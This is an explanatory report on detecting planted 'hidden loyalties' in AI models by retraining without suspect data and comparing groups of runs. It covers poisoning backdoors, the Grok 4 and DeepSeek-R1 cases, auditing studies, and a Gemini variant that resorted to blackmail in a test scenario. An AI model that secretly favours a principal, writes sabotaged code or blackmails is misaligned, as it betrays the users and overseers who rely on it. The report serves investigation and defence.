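# Retraining a model to test whether a suspected loyalty was planted

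## Hidden loyalties, training runs and the idea of the test

A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed tendency of an AI model to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the model's principal. The principal may be a head of state, a company, a military headquarters or whoever holds a certain office. Investigators who find such a tendency want to know whether somebody planted it by tampering with the model's training or whether ordinary training produced it unintentionally. One proposed test is to retrain the model without the suspect data or code and see whether the loyalty returns.

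Armed forces have particular reason to find out whether a suspected loyalty was planted. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023, and that the contracts cover intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and strategic planning. In security engineering, "integrity" means that a system is free of secret or unauthorised changes. Banerjee and Aarne fear failures such as analysts' tools that underrate an adversary and autonomous weapons that do not fire on targets displaying a certain mark. A model that secretly favoured one commander over another would be a similar failure.

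### Origin and content

Banerjee and Aarne use "secret loyalty" for a form of attack in which somebody has trained a model to scheme on an attacker's behalf. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines the term more broadly, to cover any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests when nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. This report uses "hidden loyalty" in the broader sense, without implying how the tendency arose, because an investigation has to start from the behaviour before anyone knows the cause.

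The 2026 post *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a schemer's motive from its content, two things that discussions of the subject tend to conflate. A schemer is a model that pursues a concealed goal while appearing to cooperate. An attacker may have inserted the motive, or it may have emerged from training by accident. The motive may be loyalty to a principal or something else, such as an ideology. The post gives an example of each of the four combinations.

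| | Loyalty to a principal | Some other hidden motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | A laboratory employee tampers with late-stage training data to make the model loyal to that employee | An extremist poisons early training data to insert an ideology |
| **Accidental** | A badly designed reward leads the model to settle into loyalty to the company's chief executive | The model acquires a drive for self-preservation during training |

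The post's author expects most real cases to be either planted loyalties or accidental motives of other kinds. An accidental loyalty is still quite possible, for several reasons. A model that knows who made it needs only a simple goal to be loyal to its maker. Serving the chief executive may have been a good stand-in for whatever the training rewarded. People and fictional characters are also often loyal to their creators, so the training text contains many examples. The post offers no experiments to support these conjectures.

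A model that is loyal to a principal may work out what the principal wants and promote it at other people's expense. It may do better work, or ignore its restrictions, when it believes a task comes from the principal. It may also flatter the principal and trust the principal's word too readily. Either a planted or an accidental loyalty could produce any of these signs.

Whether a loyalty was planted or arose by accident matters because the remedies differ. Access controls and code review can keep an intruder out, and the threat of punishment may deter one, but these measures don't prevent a loyalty that ordinary training produces. An armed force that wrongly concludes it was attacked will look for a culprit and then retrain the model on the same flawed instructions. If it wrongly concludes that the loyalty was an accident, it will leave theculprit with access to its systems.

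### How training produces a model

The models are neural networks, in which layers of simple calculating units pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which starts as a random number. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a large stock of examples, so no programmer writes down the model's dispositions. Banerjee and Aarne write that security software can flag an altered line in a conventional program, whereas poisoned training examples merge into the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace. They cite research at the AI company Anthropic in which only 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, most of them weights).

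The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as dialogues that show how an assistant should reply. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program that does the scoring is called the reward code. Developers usually alternate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with testing until they are satisfied with the results.

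*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a full description of training involves. It covers a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The team then trained the models on 100 billion tokens of material selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, so that they could handle long documents. After that, the team fine-tuned the models on worked examples, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning. The team released the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, from which it can resume. Few developers of leading models publish nearly this much, so investigators who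 want to repeat a training run will usually need the developer's help.

A recipe is everything the developers decide before training starts: data, code, settings and the order of the stages. A run is one execution of a recipe, and it produces one model. The same recipe can produce different models because training involves random choices. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices under the developers' control. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction between a recipe and a run with ten runs at each of five model sizes, all using the same data, code and settings but different seeds. The seed determined the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches. Each run saved 154 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the last of 143,000 steps. Reinforcement learning adds more random choices because the model generates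 its answers partly by chance before the reward code scores them.

### Two cases in which behaviour left the origin open

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot model Grok 4, which sometimes searched online for Musk's stance on an issue before offering an opinion (The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, 2025). Willison (*Grok*, 2025) reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model's visible reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and the remark that his stance could provide context "given his influence".

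Willison checked the most obvious cause, the system prompt, which contains the instructions an operator places ahead of every conversation. He got Grok to repeat it and found nothing about Musk. For controversial questions, it instructed Grok to use sources that represent all parties. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and that its reasoning led from there to Musk's opinions. When he changed the wording to ask whom "one" should support, Grok ran general searches and drew up a table of arguments on both sides, which fitted his guess. The behaviour also varied, as another user asked the original question and saw Grok look for its own earlier statements and give the opposite answer.

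xAI's explanation was much the same. In a note added to the system prompt, which The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quoted, the company wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. Two days later it listed the behaviour among "a couple of issues" that it had investigated. The model, xAI explained, reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended, and xAI's wording amounts to the same.

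That account may well be right, but it relies on the company's statement and the model's visible reasoning. The 2026 post on secret loyalties mentions another accidental route, in which agreeing with Musk was a good proxy for reward during training. Deliberately adding material to the training data could also have led to the same searches. When The Decoder reported the story, xAI had published no technical documentation of Grok 4's training data and methods, so outsiders had nothing to check these explanations against.

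The other case concerns DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affected the quality of the model's code (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security and combined each with 121 configurations of trigger words, which told the model whom it was coding for and were irrelevant to the task. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts for each model tested. Another language model graded the code for vulnerabilities. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when compared with a human grader on 85 responses.

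In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without trigger words. It wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2% of cases when the system prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out an especially bad result, because the company gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. This suspicion has some statistical support. Each configuration had 50 tasks sent five times each, so 27.2% is 68 of 250 responses. If the baseline also used 250 responses, the gap is a little over two standard errors (the usual measure of sampling noise), and chance alone would produce one or two increases of that size among 121 configurations. Noise is a less likely explanation for other findings. CrowdStrike reports statistically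 significant increases for several triggers, including mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled such requests.

CrowdStrike ran the raw model without the filters that surround DeepSeek's app, so it could conclude that the refusals came from the weights. It could only guess how they got there. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. The model may then have learned to associate certain names with bad qualities, and worse code may have followed as a side effect. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code on purpose, but said it lacked enough information to assess the reason. If its guess is right, DeepSeek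 trained the model deliberately for its own purposes, the worse code was an unintended effect, and nobody tampered with the model.

Willison ruled out the system prompt as the cause, and CrowdStrike ruled out the app's filters, but neither investigation traced the behaviour back beyond the model's weights. Testing more prompts would have given a more detailed picture of the behaviour without showing how training had produced it. Finding that out requires examining the training itself, or changing it and observing the effect.

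### An invented example

In an invented case, an army uses a command-support model to summarise reports, draft orders and pass requests between staffs. Its developers trained it to obey "the lawful commander", but nothing in its training settles who that is when two headquarters both claim command.

In exercises that stage a dispute between two headquarters, the model sides with one general's headquarters. It drafts that headquarters' orders promptly and in full, finds reasons to query the rival's orders, and gives more weight to the general's reports than to equally good reports from the other side. When the investigators swap the names of the two headquarters and change nothing else, the model favors whichever one now has the general's name. Neither the developers nor the army had disclosed this preference, and the people interviewed deny knowing of it.

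The investigators have identified two suspect ingredients, meaning pieces of data or code that may have planted the loyalty. The first is a batch of dialogues that a contractor wrote for fine-tuning, in many of which staff officers defer to this general. The second is an edit to the reward code that changed how the program scored answers about conflicting orders.

### The test and the explanations it has to separate

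The test is to repeat the same training without the suspect data or code (a "clean rerun") and see whether the loyalty still appears. In the example, the developers would remove the contractor's dialogues, undo the edit to the reward code, repeat the training and put the new model through the same exercises. Web and news searches in December 2026 found no public report of anyone running this test on a military model.

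Suspected tampering prompts the investigation. Tampering is an unauthorised change to training data, training code or weights, made to give the model a disposition. If the contractor or the author of the edit planted the loyalty, and the rest of the training recipe does not tend to produce it, clean reruns should usually produce models that do not favour the general.

The fault may instead lie in an ambiguous specification, meaning training instructions or rewards that leave open how the model should act in some situation. "Obey the lawful commander" is ambiguous when command is in dispute. If two headquarters then send the model contradictory orders, its response may depend on training material unrelated to the dispute. For example, if the general's headquarters issued most of the orders in the routine exercise records that the developers used for fine-tuning, the model could have learned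 to treat that headquarters as the normal source of lawful orders. Most runs of the training recipe would then end in the same loyalty, with or without the contractor's dialogues.

The records may also favour neither side, and the model's choice in this one run may have been due to chance. If so, some models trained with other seeds would side with the general and some with the rival, while others might refer the dispute to a higher authority. The explanations can overlap, since a small push has most effect on a question that the rest of the training recipe leaves open.

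If the loyalty returns in a clean rerun, without the suspect dialogues and edit, the training recipe can evidently produce it without them. If it does not return, tampering would explain the difference, but so would chance, because the new run might have come out differently even with the dialogues and the edit included.

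## The view that a clean rerun is the most direct evidence of cause

To say that the contractor's dialogues caused the model's loyalty is to say that the model would not have favoured the general if the developers had trained it without them. Most evidence bears on that claim only indirectly. Investigators can read the dialogues and find them deferential, question the contractor, or search the network for traces of the dialogues, but they then have to estimate the result of a training run that never took place. In a clean rerun, developers train the model without the dialogues, so investigators can observe the result.

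A rerun also separates the effect of the suspect ingredient from the effects of other changes. Developers change many things between model versions, so if the loyalty first appeared in the version that included the dialogues, any other change made at the same time could explain it. In a rerun, the developers change only what the investigators name, and comparing the results requires no theory of how a network stores a disposition.

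### The classical formula

Statisticians were already measuring influence in this way in the 1970s. Let *D* be the training data, *z* one item in it, and *m* any measurement that one can make on a finished model. Then:

influence of *z* = *m*(model trained on *D*) − *m*(model trained on *D* without *z*)

A positive result means that the item raised the measurement. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, describe leave-one-out influence, the version common in machine learning. It measures the model's loss on a test example, which rises as the model's answer gets worse. The loss with the item is subtracted from the loss without it, so a helpful item scores above zero. The second training uses the same settings and random starting weights as the first.

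Their illustration uses four second-hand chairs, which weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kilograms and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 centimetres high. A straight line fitted to all four predicts that a 10-kilogram chair will be about 95 centimetres high. A line fitted without the small chair predicts 100 centimetres. By the formula above, the small chair's influence on that prediction is 95 − 100, or about −5 centimetres. The same subtraction applies to the army's model. If the original model sides with the general in 88% of staged disputes and a model retrained without the dialogues does so in 52%, the measured influence of the dialogues is 36 percentage points.

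Refitting a line is quick, but retraining a network once for every training example would take thousands or millions of runs. Researchers in data attribution, the study of which training data produced which behaviour, have developed methods that need less computation. Many of these use the model's internal calculations to estimate the effect of retraining. As Karthikeyan and Søgaard note, researchers commonly score such methods against leave-one-out retraining, because the methods are meant to estimate its result. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) validated their rankings similarly in *Concept Influence*, by removing the examples that a method ranked highest, retraining the model and measuring the behaviour again.

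Karthikeyan and Søgaard reject leave-one-out influence as a gold standard for neural networks. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten characters, changing only the random starting weights between runs. The influence scores from different starting weights had almost no correlation with each other (0.04 on one dataset and under 0.01 on the other). This is a serious objection to trusting a single retrained model, and a reason to train several. The objection is weaker when the test removes a large batch, because removing one image from about a thousand has a tiny effect that random variation can easily hide, while removing a contractor's whole batch of dialogues may have a large effect.

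### Choosing the measure before training

The investigators first decide how to measure the loyalty. For the army's model, they might write 200 staged disputes and run each one twice, swapping the names of the two headquarters. A grader judges which headquarters the model served better in each of the 400 exercises. The model's score is the percentage in which it served the general's headquarters better, with a tie counting as half. A model with no preference will score about 50%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The investigators could call any model that scores above 60% loyal.

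They need to choose the measure before training because the two models will differ in many small ways. Anyone who has already seen the answers can find some exercises in which the new model looks fairer and others in which it looks just as partial. With twenty independent measures, each with a one-in-twenty chance of misleading, there is a 64% chance that at least one will mislead. An officer who wants a culprit and a contractor who wants to be cleared would pick different measures.

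The original model must also score above the threshold, or there is no measured loyalty for the rerun to remove. It may not if the loyalty depends on a trigger that the investigators don't know. Suppose the model favours the general only when an order contains a certain phrase. In exercises without the phrase, the original and the clean rerun would both score about 50%, and comparing them would not show whether the loyalty was planted.

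Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, tested how well auditors can find a hidden behaviour when they have both a clean and a compromised model. One team prepared pairs of models that performed about equally well on ordinary tasks. A second team had to work out which model was compromised and what was wrong with it, with or without hints. In one round the models were small image classifiers, and the compromised one labelled any picture containing a small coloured mark as a truck. The auditors' best method measured how each model reacted to slight, deliberately chosen changes in the pictures. Using it, they identified the compromised model in 82% of cases, and in every case after a hint directed them to trucks, but they never recovered the mark.

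The auditors had more trouble with language models. They needed no hints when the behaviour came from a hidden system prompt, because they could trick the model into revealing it. In the other three rounds the behaviour was in the weights. With a few hints, the auditors found that one model promoted a detergent brand, and with strong hints they found that another lacked knowledge of Harry Potter. The third model had learned to describe incurable diseases as curable. After a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, the auditors noticed that its stories tended to end happily, but they did not work out what it had learned.

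A clean rerun would give the army's investigators a similar pair of models, but in this study such a pair was rarely enough. The study's models were small, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the teams were short of time and computing power, so better-equipped auditors might do better. The army's investigators also have a strong hint, since they know that disputes between headquarters bring out the preference. If the rerun model shows no preference in exercises with such disputes, they can say that this preference has gone, though they can't rule out a loyalty with a trigger they never tried.

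### From the suspect ingredient to the result

Next the investigators list exactly what the developers will remove, down to the files of dialogues and the lines of reward code. They should treat the contractor's batch as a whole. Karthikeyan and Søgaard show why with a diagram in which two neighbouring points hold a boundary in place. Removing either point barely moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. Similarly, if the dialogues and the reward-code edit are each enough to produce the loyalty, removing only one will leave the loyalty in place and make that ingredient look harmless.

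Four reruns can distinguish these possibilities. One, the full rerun, repeats the recipe with both suspect ingredients left in. The table gives the expected results if chance has no effect.

| What the developers take out | Only the dialogues matter | Only the edit matters | Either is enough | Both are needed | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full rerun) | Loyal | Loyal | Loyal | Loyal | Loyal |
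| The dialogues | Not loyal | Loyal | Loyal | Not loyal | Loyal |
| The edit | Loyal | Not loyal | Loyal | Not loyal | Loyal |
| Both | Not loyal | Not loyal | Not loyal | Not loyal | Loyal |

The developers can resume from the last checkpoint saved before the suspect ingredient entered training, instead of starting again from random weights. The dialogues entered during fine-tuning, so the reruns can start from the base model. If the edit were the only suspect, the reruns could start from the fine-tuned model and repeat just the reinforcement learning.

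A rerun may also be able to stop early. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, these models scored much like the released versions, which had also gone through the later training stages. A rerun to investigate a safety property from those tests in Gemini could therefore probably stop after SFT, but the researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families. In the army's case, stopping there would miss any effect of the reward code.

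Investigators who remove data must decide whether to replace it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes a relevant experiment, in which researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo project. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model often doubted that the year was really 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when the researchers used the Olmo project's own answers, which other companies' models had written.

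The team then changed the data for only the 734 prompts where at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for these prompts removed the confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail, using 540 prompts whose answers involved role-play. The researchers think that when they drop the clearest examples, related behaviour elsewhere in the data produces the same result, though they could not say exactly how.

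Rerunning the training without the contractor's dialogues shows how the model would have turned out had the contractor delivered nothing. If the developers instead substitute dialogues in which officers treat both headquarters alike, they also train the model to be even-handed. That could remove a loyalty that came from somewhere else, and the investigators would wrongly blame the contractor. Dropping the dialogues is therefore the cleaner test of cause, although it makes the training slightly shorter. To check whether the shortening matters, the developers can add a control-removal rerun, in which they take out the same number of unsuspected dialogues. For the reward code, they can restore the version from before the edit.

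The developers then run the training with everything else unchanged. They should train full reruns alongside the clean ones, because software and equipment may have changed since the original run. They should also train more than one of each to allow for chance. Someone not involved in the grading gives each finished model a random code name. The graders score the answers without knowing which model wrote them, so they can't resolve doubtful cases in the direction they expect. The investigators match names to models only after recording every score. The models also need to look alike. In the round of the Evil Twin study on incurable diseases, the auditors could see at once that only one of the two models contained the add-on modules that a common fine-tuning method leaves behind.

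### What removal and retraining have shown

The clearest published example concerns a fault that nobody planted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, traces a change in OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. After fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction. Its compliance rate rose from 0% to 95% on a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words.

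To find the responsible data, the researchers built a probe, in this case a direction in the model's internal activity that separates complying from refusing. They used it to rank all 378,000 pairs in the preference data. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected answer refused. The researchers removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8%, and repeated the preference training from the fine-tuned checkpoint. They tested the new model on 120 prompts they had set aside, with 100 answers to each. The rate of harmful answers was 63% lower than in a model retrained on the unmodified data.

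Goodfire's design included the main comparisons the army would need. The researchers retrained the model on unmodified data, which is a full rerun, and again after removing pairs at random, which is a control-removal rerun. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs cut the behaviour by 78%, more than removing them did, as expected, because swapped labels train the model in the opposite direction. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and dropping every pair that involved the worst four cut the behaviour by 84%. Since removing the top-ranked pairs left more than a third of the behaviour, the probe probably missed some of the responsible data.

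Other researchers have tested the method on data they knew to be bad. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the preferred answers, and the trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its responses, whatever the subject. They traced the behavior to the altered data and removed it. The same methods only partly reduced two faults that nobody had planted: invented web links and flattery of people who asked nonsensical physics questions. Ai2, which develops Olmo, points out that outsiders could trace such faults to individual training examples because it publishes the data.

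Kowal and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Removing the examples that their methods ranked highest substantially reduced the models' "evil" scores. In some cases, training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples produced a more malicious model than training on the whole mixture. Investigators could also run the test in reverse by adding the contractor's dialogues to a recipe that normally produces an impartial model.

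Rosser and Lee got very different results in a 2026 post on data filtering. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They used several attribution methods to score how much each example contributed to each behaviour. They then retrained without the top 10% of examples, and in a second round without the top 25%, and compared the results with those from removing the same number at random. For every behaviour except refusal, targeted removal generally did no better than random.

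Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained anything like the phrase about valid feelings, yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible for it did not make the model use it less. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, every behaviour except refusal still increased, though some increased less. They suspect that the starting model had already learned most of these habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. Another possibility is that the influence is spread faintly across the whole dataset. Removal worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint, before a stage of training that included assistant-style material. A rerun can therefore start too late, after the model has already learned the disposition.

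Rosser and Lee also checked that their methods worked on a case where they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.72% of the time. Removing all the financial examples reduced this to zero, whereas removing 6,000 examples at random reduced it only to 13.94%.

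One commenter thought the post's title mildly misleading, and an author agreed that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. Pretraining filtering has had more encouraging results. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from pretraining data and greatly weakened the models' medical abilities. The filtering worked better on larger models. However, medical knowledge is a capability, and a loyalty may behave differently. Rosser and Lee also found that stripping bold markers from training examples did not reduce the model's use of bold. Another commenter disputed this, because their quick replication suggested that stripping the markers from the right examples does help.

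The failed removals count in favour of retraining as a test of cause. Only retraining showed that the model acquired the habit without the examples that tell users their feelings are valid, which look like the obvious source, or the examples that the attribution methods ranked as responsible. Similarly, if the army's model were still loyal to the general after being retrained without the contractor's dialogues, the investigators would learn that the dialogues were not needed to produce the loyalty, however obvious a source they had seemed.

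The army's case also resembles the experiment with financial advice more than the failed removals, because its investigators start with a named batch from a known source and can remove all of it. They don't have to search a whole dataset for the examples responsible. But the financial advice made up half of the training data, and a contractor's batch might be a small fraction of a large model's fine-tuning set and have a correspondingly weaker effect.

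Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and repeated only one late stage of training. Rosser and Lee reduced the computation further by training a small set of added weights on 1% of the full fine-tuning data. None of the experiments tested for loyalty to a person. Where researchers had planted the bad data themselves, they knew what to remove. Someone who had really tampered with an army's model would want to hide the data, so investigators might remove only the part they had found.

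## The view that only groups of runs can show a cause

A clean rerun lets investigators observe a result they would otherwise have to estimate, but only for one of the many models the same recipe could have produced. If the first clean rerun favours the general in 52% of staged disputes, a second with another seed might do so in 85%. On this view, removing the dialogues changes the distribution of possible models, and one rerun is a single draw from that distribution, so investigators have to compare groups of runs.

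### Influence as a change in a distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, put this idea into mathematical form. Let *X* be a measurement on a model trained with all the data, and *Y* the same measurement on a model trained without the item *z*. Both vary from run to run. Then:

distributional influence of *z* = Δ(distribution of *X*, distribution of *Y*)

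Here Δ stands for any rule that measures the difference between two distributions. The paper lists three.

| Version | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | average of *X* − average of *Y* | How far removal lowers the average result |
| Variance influence | variance of *Y* − variance of *X* | How much more the results scatter after removal |
| Wasserstein influence | Wasserstein distance between *X* and *Y* | How far, at a minimum, one would have to move the results of one group to match the other |

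The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose ten full reruns of the army's recipe all score 70%, while five of ten clean reruns score 95% and the other five score 45%. Both groups average 70%, so the mean influence of the dialogues is zero. But the variance is 0 in the full reruns and 625 in the clean ones, and the Wasserstein distance between the groups is 25 points. With a 60% threshold for loyalty, the dialogues raise the share of loyal models from half to all.

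Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a real but milder case in a small curve-fitting problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly, but predictions then varied widely between the retrained models.

The framework from Mlodozeniec and colleagues also addresses part of Karthikeyan and Søgaard's objection to leave-one-out retraining. They regard the method as noisy but valid, because enough runs would reveal even the slight effect of removing one example.

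### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide whether to include the contractor's dialogues, trains a model and gives the investigators only its score. The more reliably they can guess from the score whether the dialogues were included, the more influence the dialogues have.

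The investigators may think the developer removed the dialogues when the developer kept them, or the reverse. Moving the cut-off score makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. Panda and colleagues plot the two error rates against each other in a trade-off curve, which holds more information than an average. In their example, removing one harmful item always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who can retrain only once should remove the first item, while one who will retrain many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

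Training consists of a great many similar small steps, and Panda and colleagues prove that the trade-off curve then approaches the one for two bell curves of equal width. A single number, μ, describes it:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

The two error rates are α and β, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. In effect, μ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Suppose full reruns of the army's recipe average 88% and clean reruns 52%. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, μ is 3.6, and investigators who use a 70% cut-off to guess which group a rerun came from will be wrong about 4% of the time. If the standard deviation is 20 points, μ is 1.8 and they will be wrong about 18% of the time. The dialogues have the same average effect in both cases, but a single rerun is much less informative in the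 second.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the data and hundreds without, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from a single run by comparing the training signals from batches that contain the suspect item with those from batches that don't. To test the method, they added 50 instructions with subtly hostile answers about Joe Biden, and 50 about abortion, to a fine-tuning set for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The fifth of the data that the method ranked most influential contained more than 60% of the Biden examples, compared with 44% for an established method that compares averages. On a poster for a 2026 conference, Panda and colleagues report that the method also picked out mostly the same examples across different seeds, scoring 0.94 out of 1 for consistency, while three older methods scored between 0.56 and 0.74.

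This shortcut could help investigators find suspect data, but it would not replace a group of reruns. It uses variation within one run to infer the effect of removing the data, so investigators never see how a model trained without the data behaves.

### This model, or models from this recipe?

The army might ask whether this particular model would have been loyal without the dialogues, and also how often the recipe produces loyal models without them (the clean-run rate). A disciplinary board judging the contractor would care most about the first question, and a developer planning the next version would care most about the second.

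Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain why the first is harder. When someone predicts how a model will turn out after a change to its data, the expected squared error has two parts:

error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results between runs

A better method can shrink the first part. The second comes from the randomness of training, so no study of the data can reduce it. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the choice of data can change the result. When they removed random 1% portions of an image classifier's training data, their predictions of its errors had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, against 0.25 for the best existing methods. An answer from this method holds for one seed, and the dialogues might make no difference with another.

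If the developers cannot hold every random choice fixed, no experiment can answer the question about the individual model outright. Mueller and Li (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, describe the same difficulty in medicine, where a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Statisticians distinguish the effects of causes, which experiments on groups can measure, from the causes of effects, which concern a single case. Knowing the average effect is not enough to settle a single case, as *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) explains.

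It does narrow the possibilities. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the tightest limits that such data allow. Let *p* be the share of full reruns that are loyal and *q* the clean-run rate, with *p* at least as large as *q*. For a loyal model that came from the full recipe, the probability that it would not have been loyal without the dialogues is:

- at least (*p* − *q*) / *p*
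- at most (1 − *q*) / *p*, or 1 if that is smaller

If 90% of full reruns and 2% of clean reruns are loyal, the probability that the dialogues caused the model's loyalty is at least 98%. If 30% of clean reruns are loyal instead, the probability is between 67% and 78%. If 60% of full reruns and 50% of clean reruns are loyal, it could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. When investigators can assume that removing the dialogues never makes an impartial model loyal, the probability equals the lower limit. A disciplinary board therefore also needs groups of runs, even though it is judging the origin of only one model's loyalty.

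### Three groups of runs

The basic design has three arms: several full reruns, several clean reruns and several control-removal reruns, which leave out unsuspected material instead. The expected results depend on which of the three explanations of the army's model is correct.

| Explanation | Full reruns | Clean reruns | Control-removal reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering through the suspect ingredients | Most are loyal | Few or none are loyal | Most are loyal |
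| Ambiguous specification that steers most runs the same way | Most are loyal | Most are loyal | Most are loyal |
| Chance | Some are loyal | About the same share are loyal | About the same share are loyal |

Mixed results are also possible. If nearly all full reruns and 40% of clean reruns are loyal, the specification probably doesn't settle whether the model should be loyal, and the dialogues make loyalty more likely. If few full reruns are loyal, the original run may have been a fluke, the developers may have failed to reproduce the recipe, or somebody may have altered the finished weights directly, which rerunning the recipe would not reproduce.

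The original model should not count as one of the full reruns. The investigators are studying it because it is loyal, so including it would inflate the share of loyal models in that arm.

The control-removal arm shows how much of a change comes from shorter training alone. *LoRIF* (2026), a study of data attribution, also notes this effect in its comparisons with a model trained on all the data. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) used a similar control with image generators. Over repeated retraining, deleting the images rated most influential changed the finished models more, and more consistently, than deleting the same number at random. If the army's clean and control-removal reruns both lose the loyalty, investigators should suspect that the loyalty is so fragile that almost any change to the data removes it.

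Reinforcement learning complicates the test because the model trains on its own answers. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) analyses cases like this, in which removing an early item also changes the later data. A model trained without the contractor's dialogues will write different answers, receive different scores and learn from those. The developers should allow these changes, since they are part of the dialogues' effect. If the developers reused the original model's answers, they would measure only the dialogues' direct effect, and those answers might bring back some of the loyalty.

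### The noise floor

Before interpreting a difference between arms, investigators need to know how much results vary when the developers change only the seed. This spread between runs is the noise floor. Scoring a model on 400 exercises introduces a separate measurement error of about 2.5 percentage points. Using more exercises reduces that error but not the spread between runs.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They built several new training sets to improve a disappointing accuracy score before they measured how much the score varied between seeds. When they trained one unchanged recipe with three seeds, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

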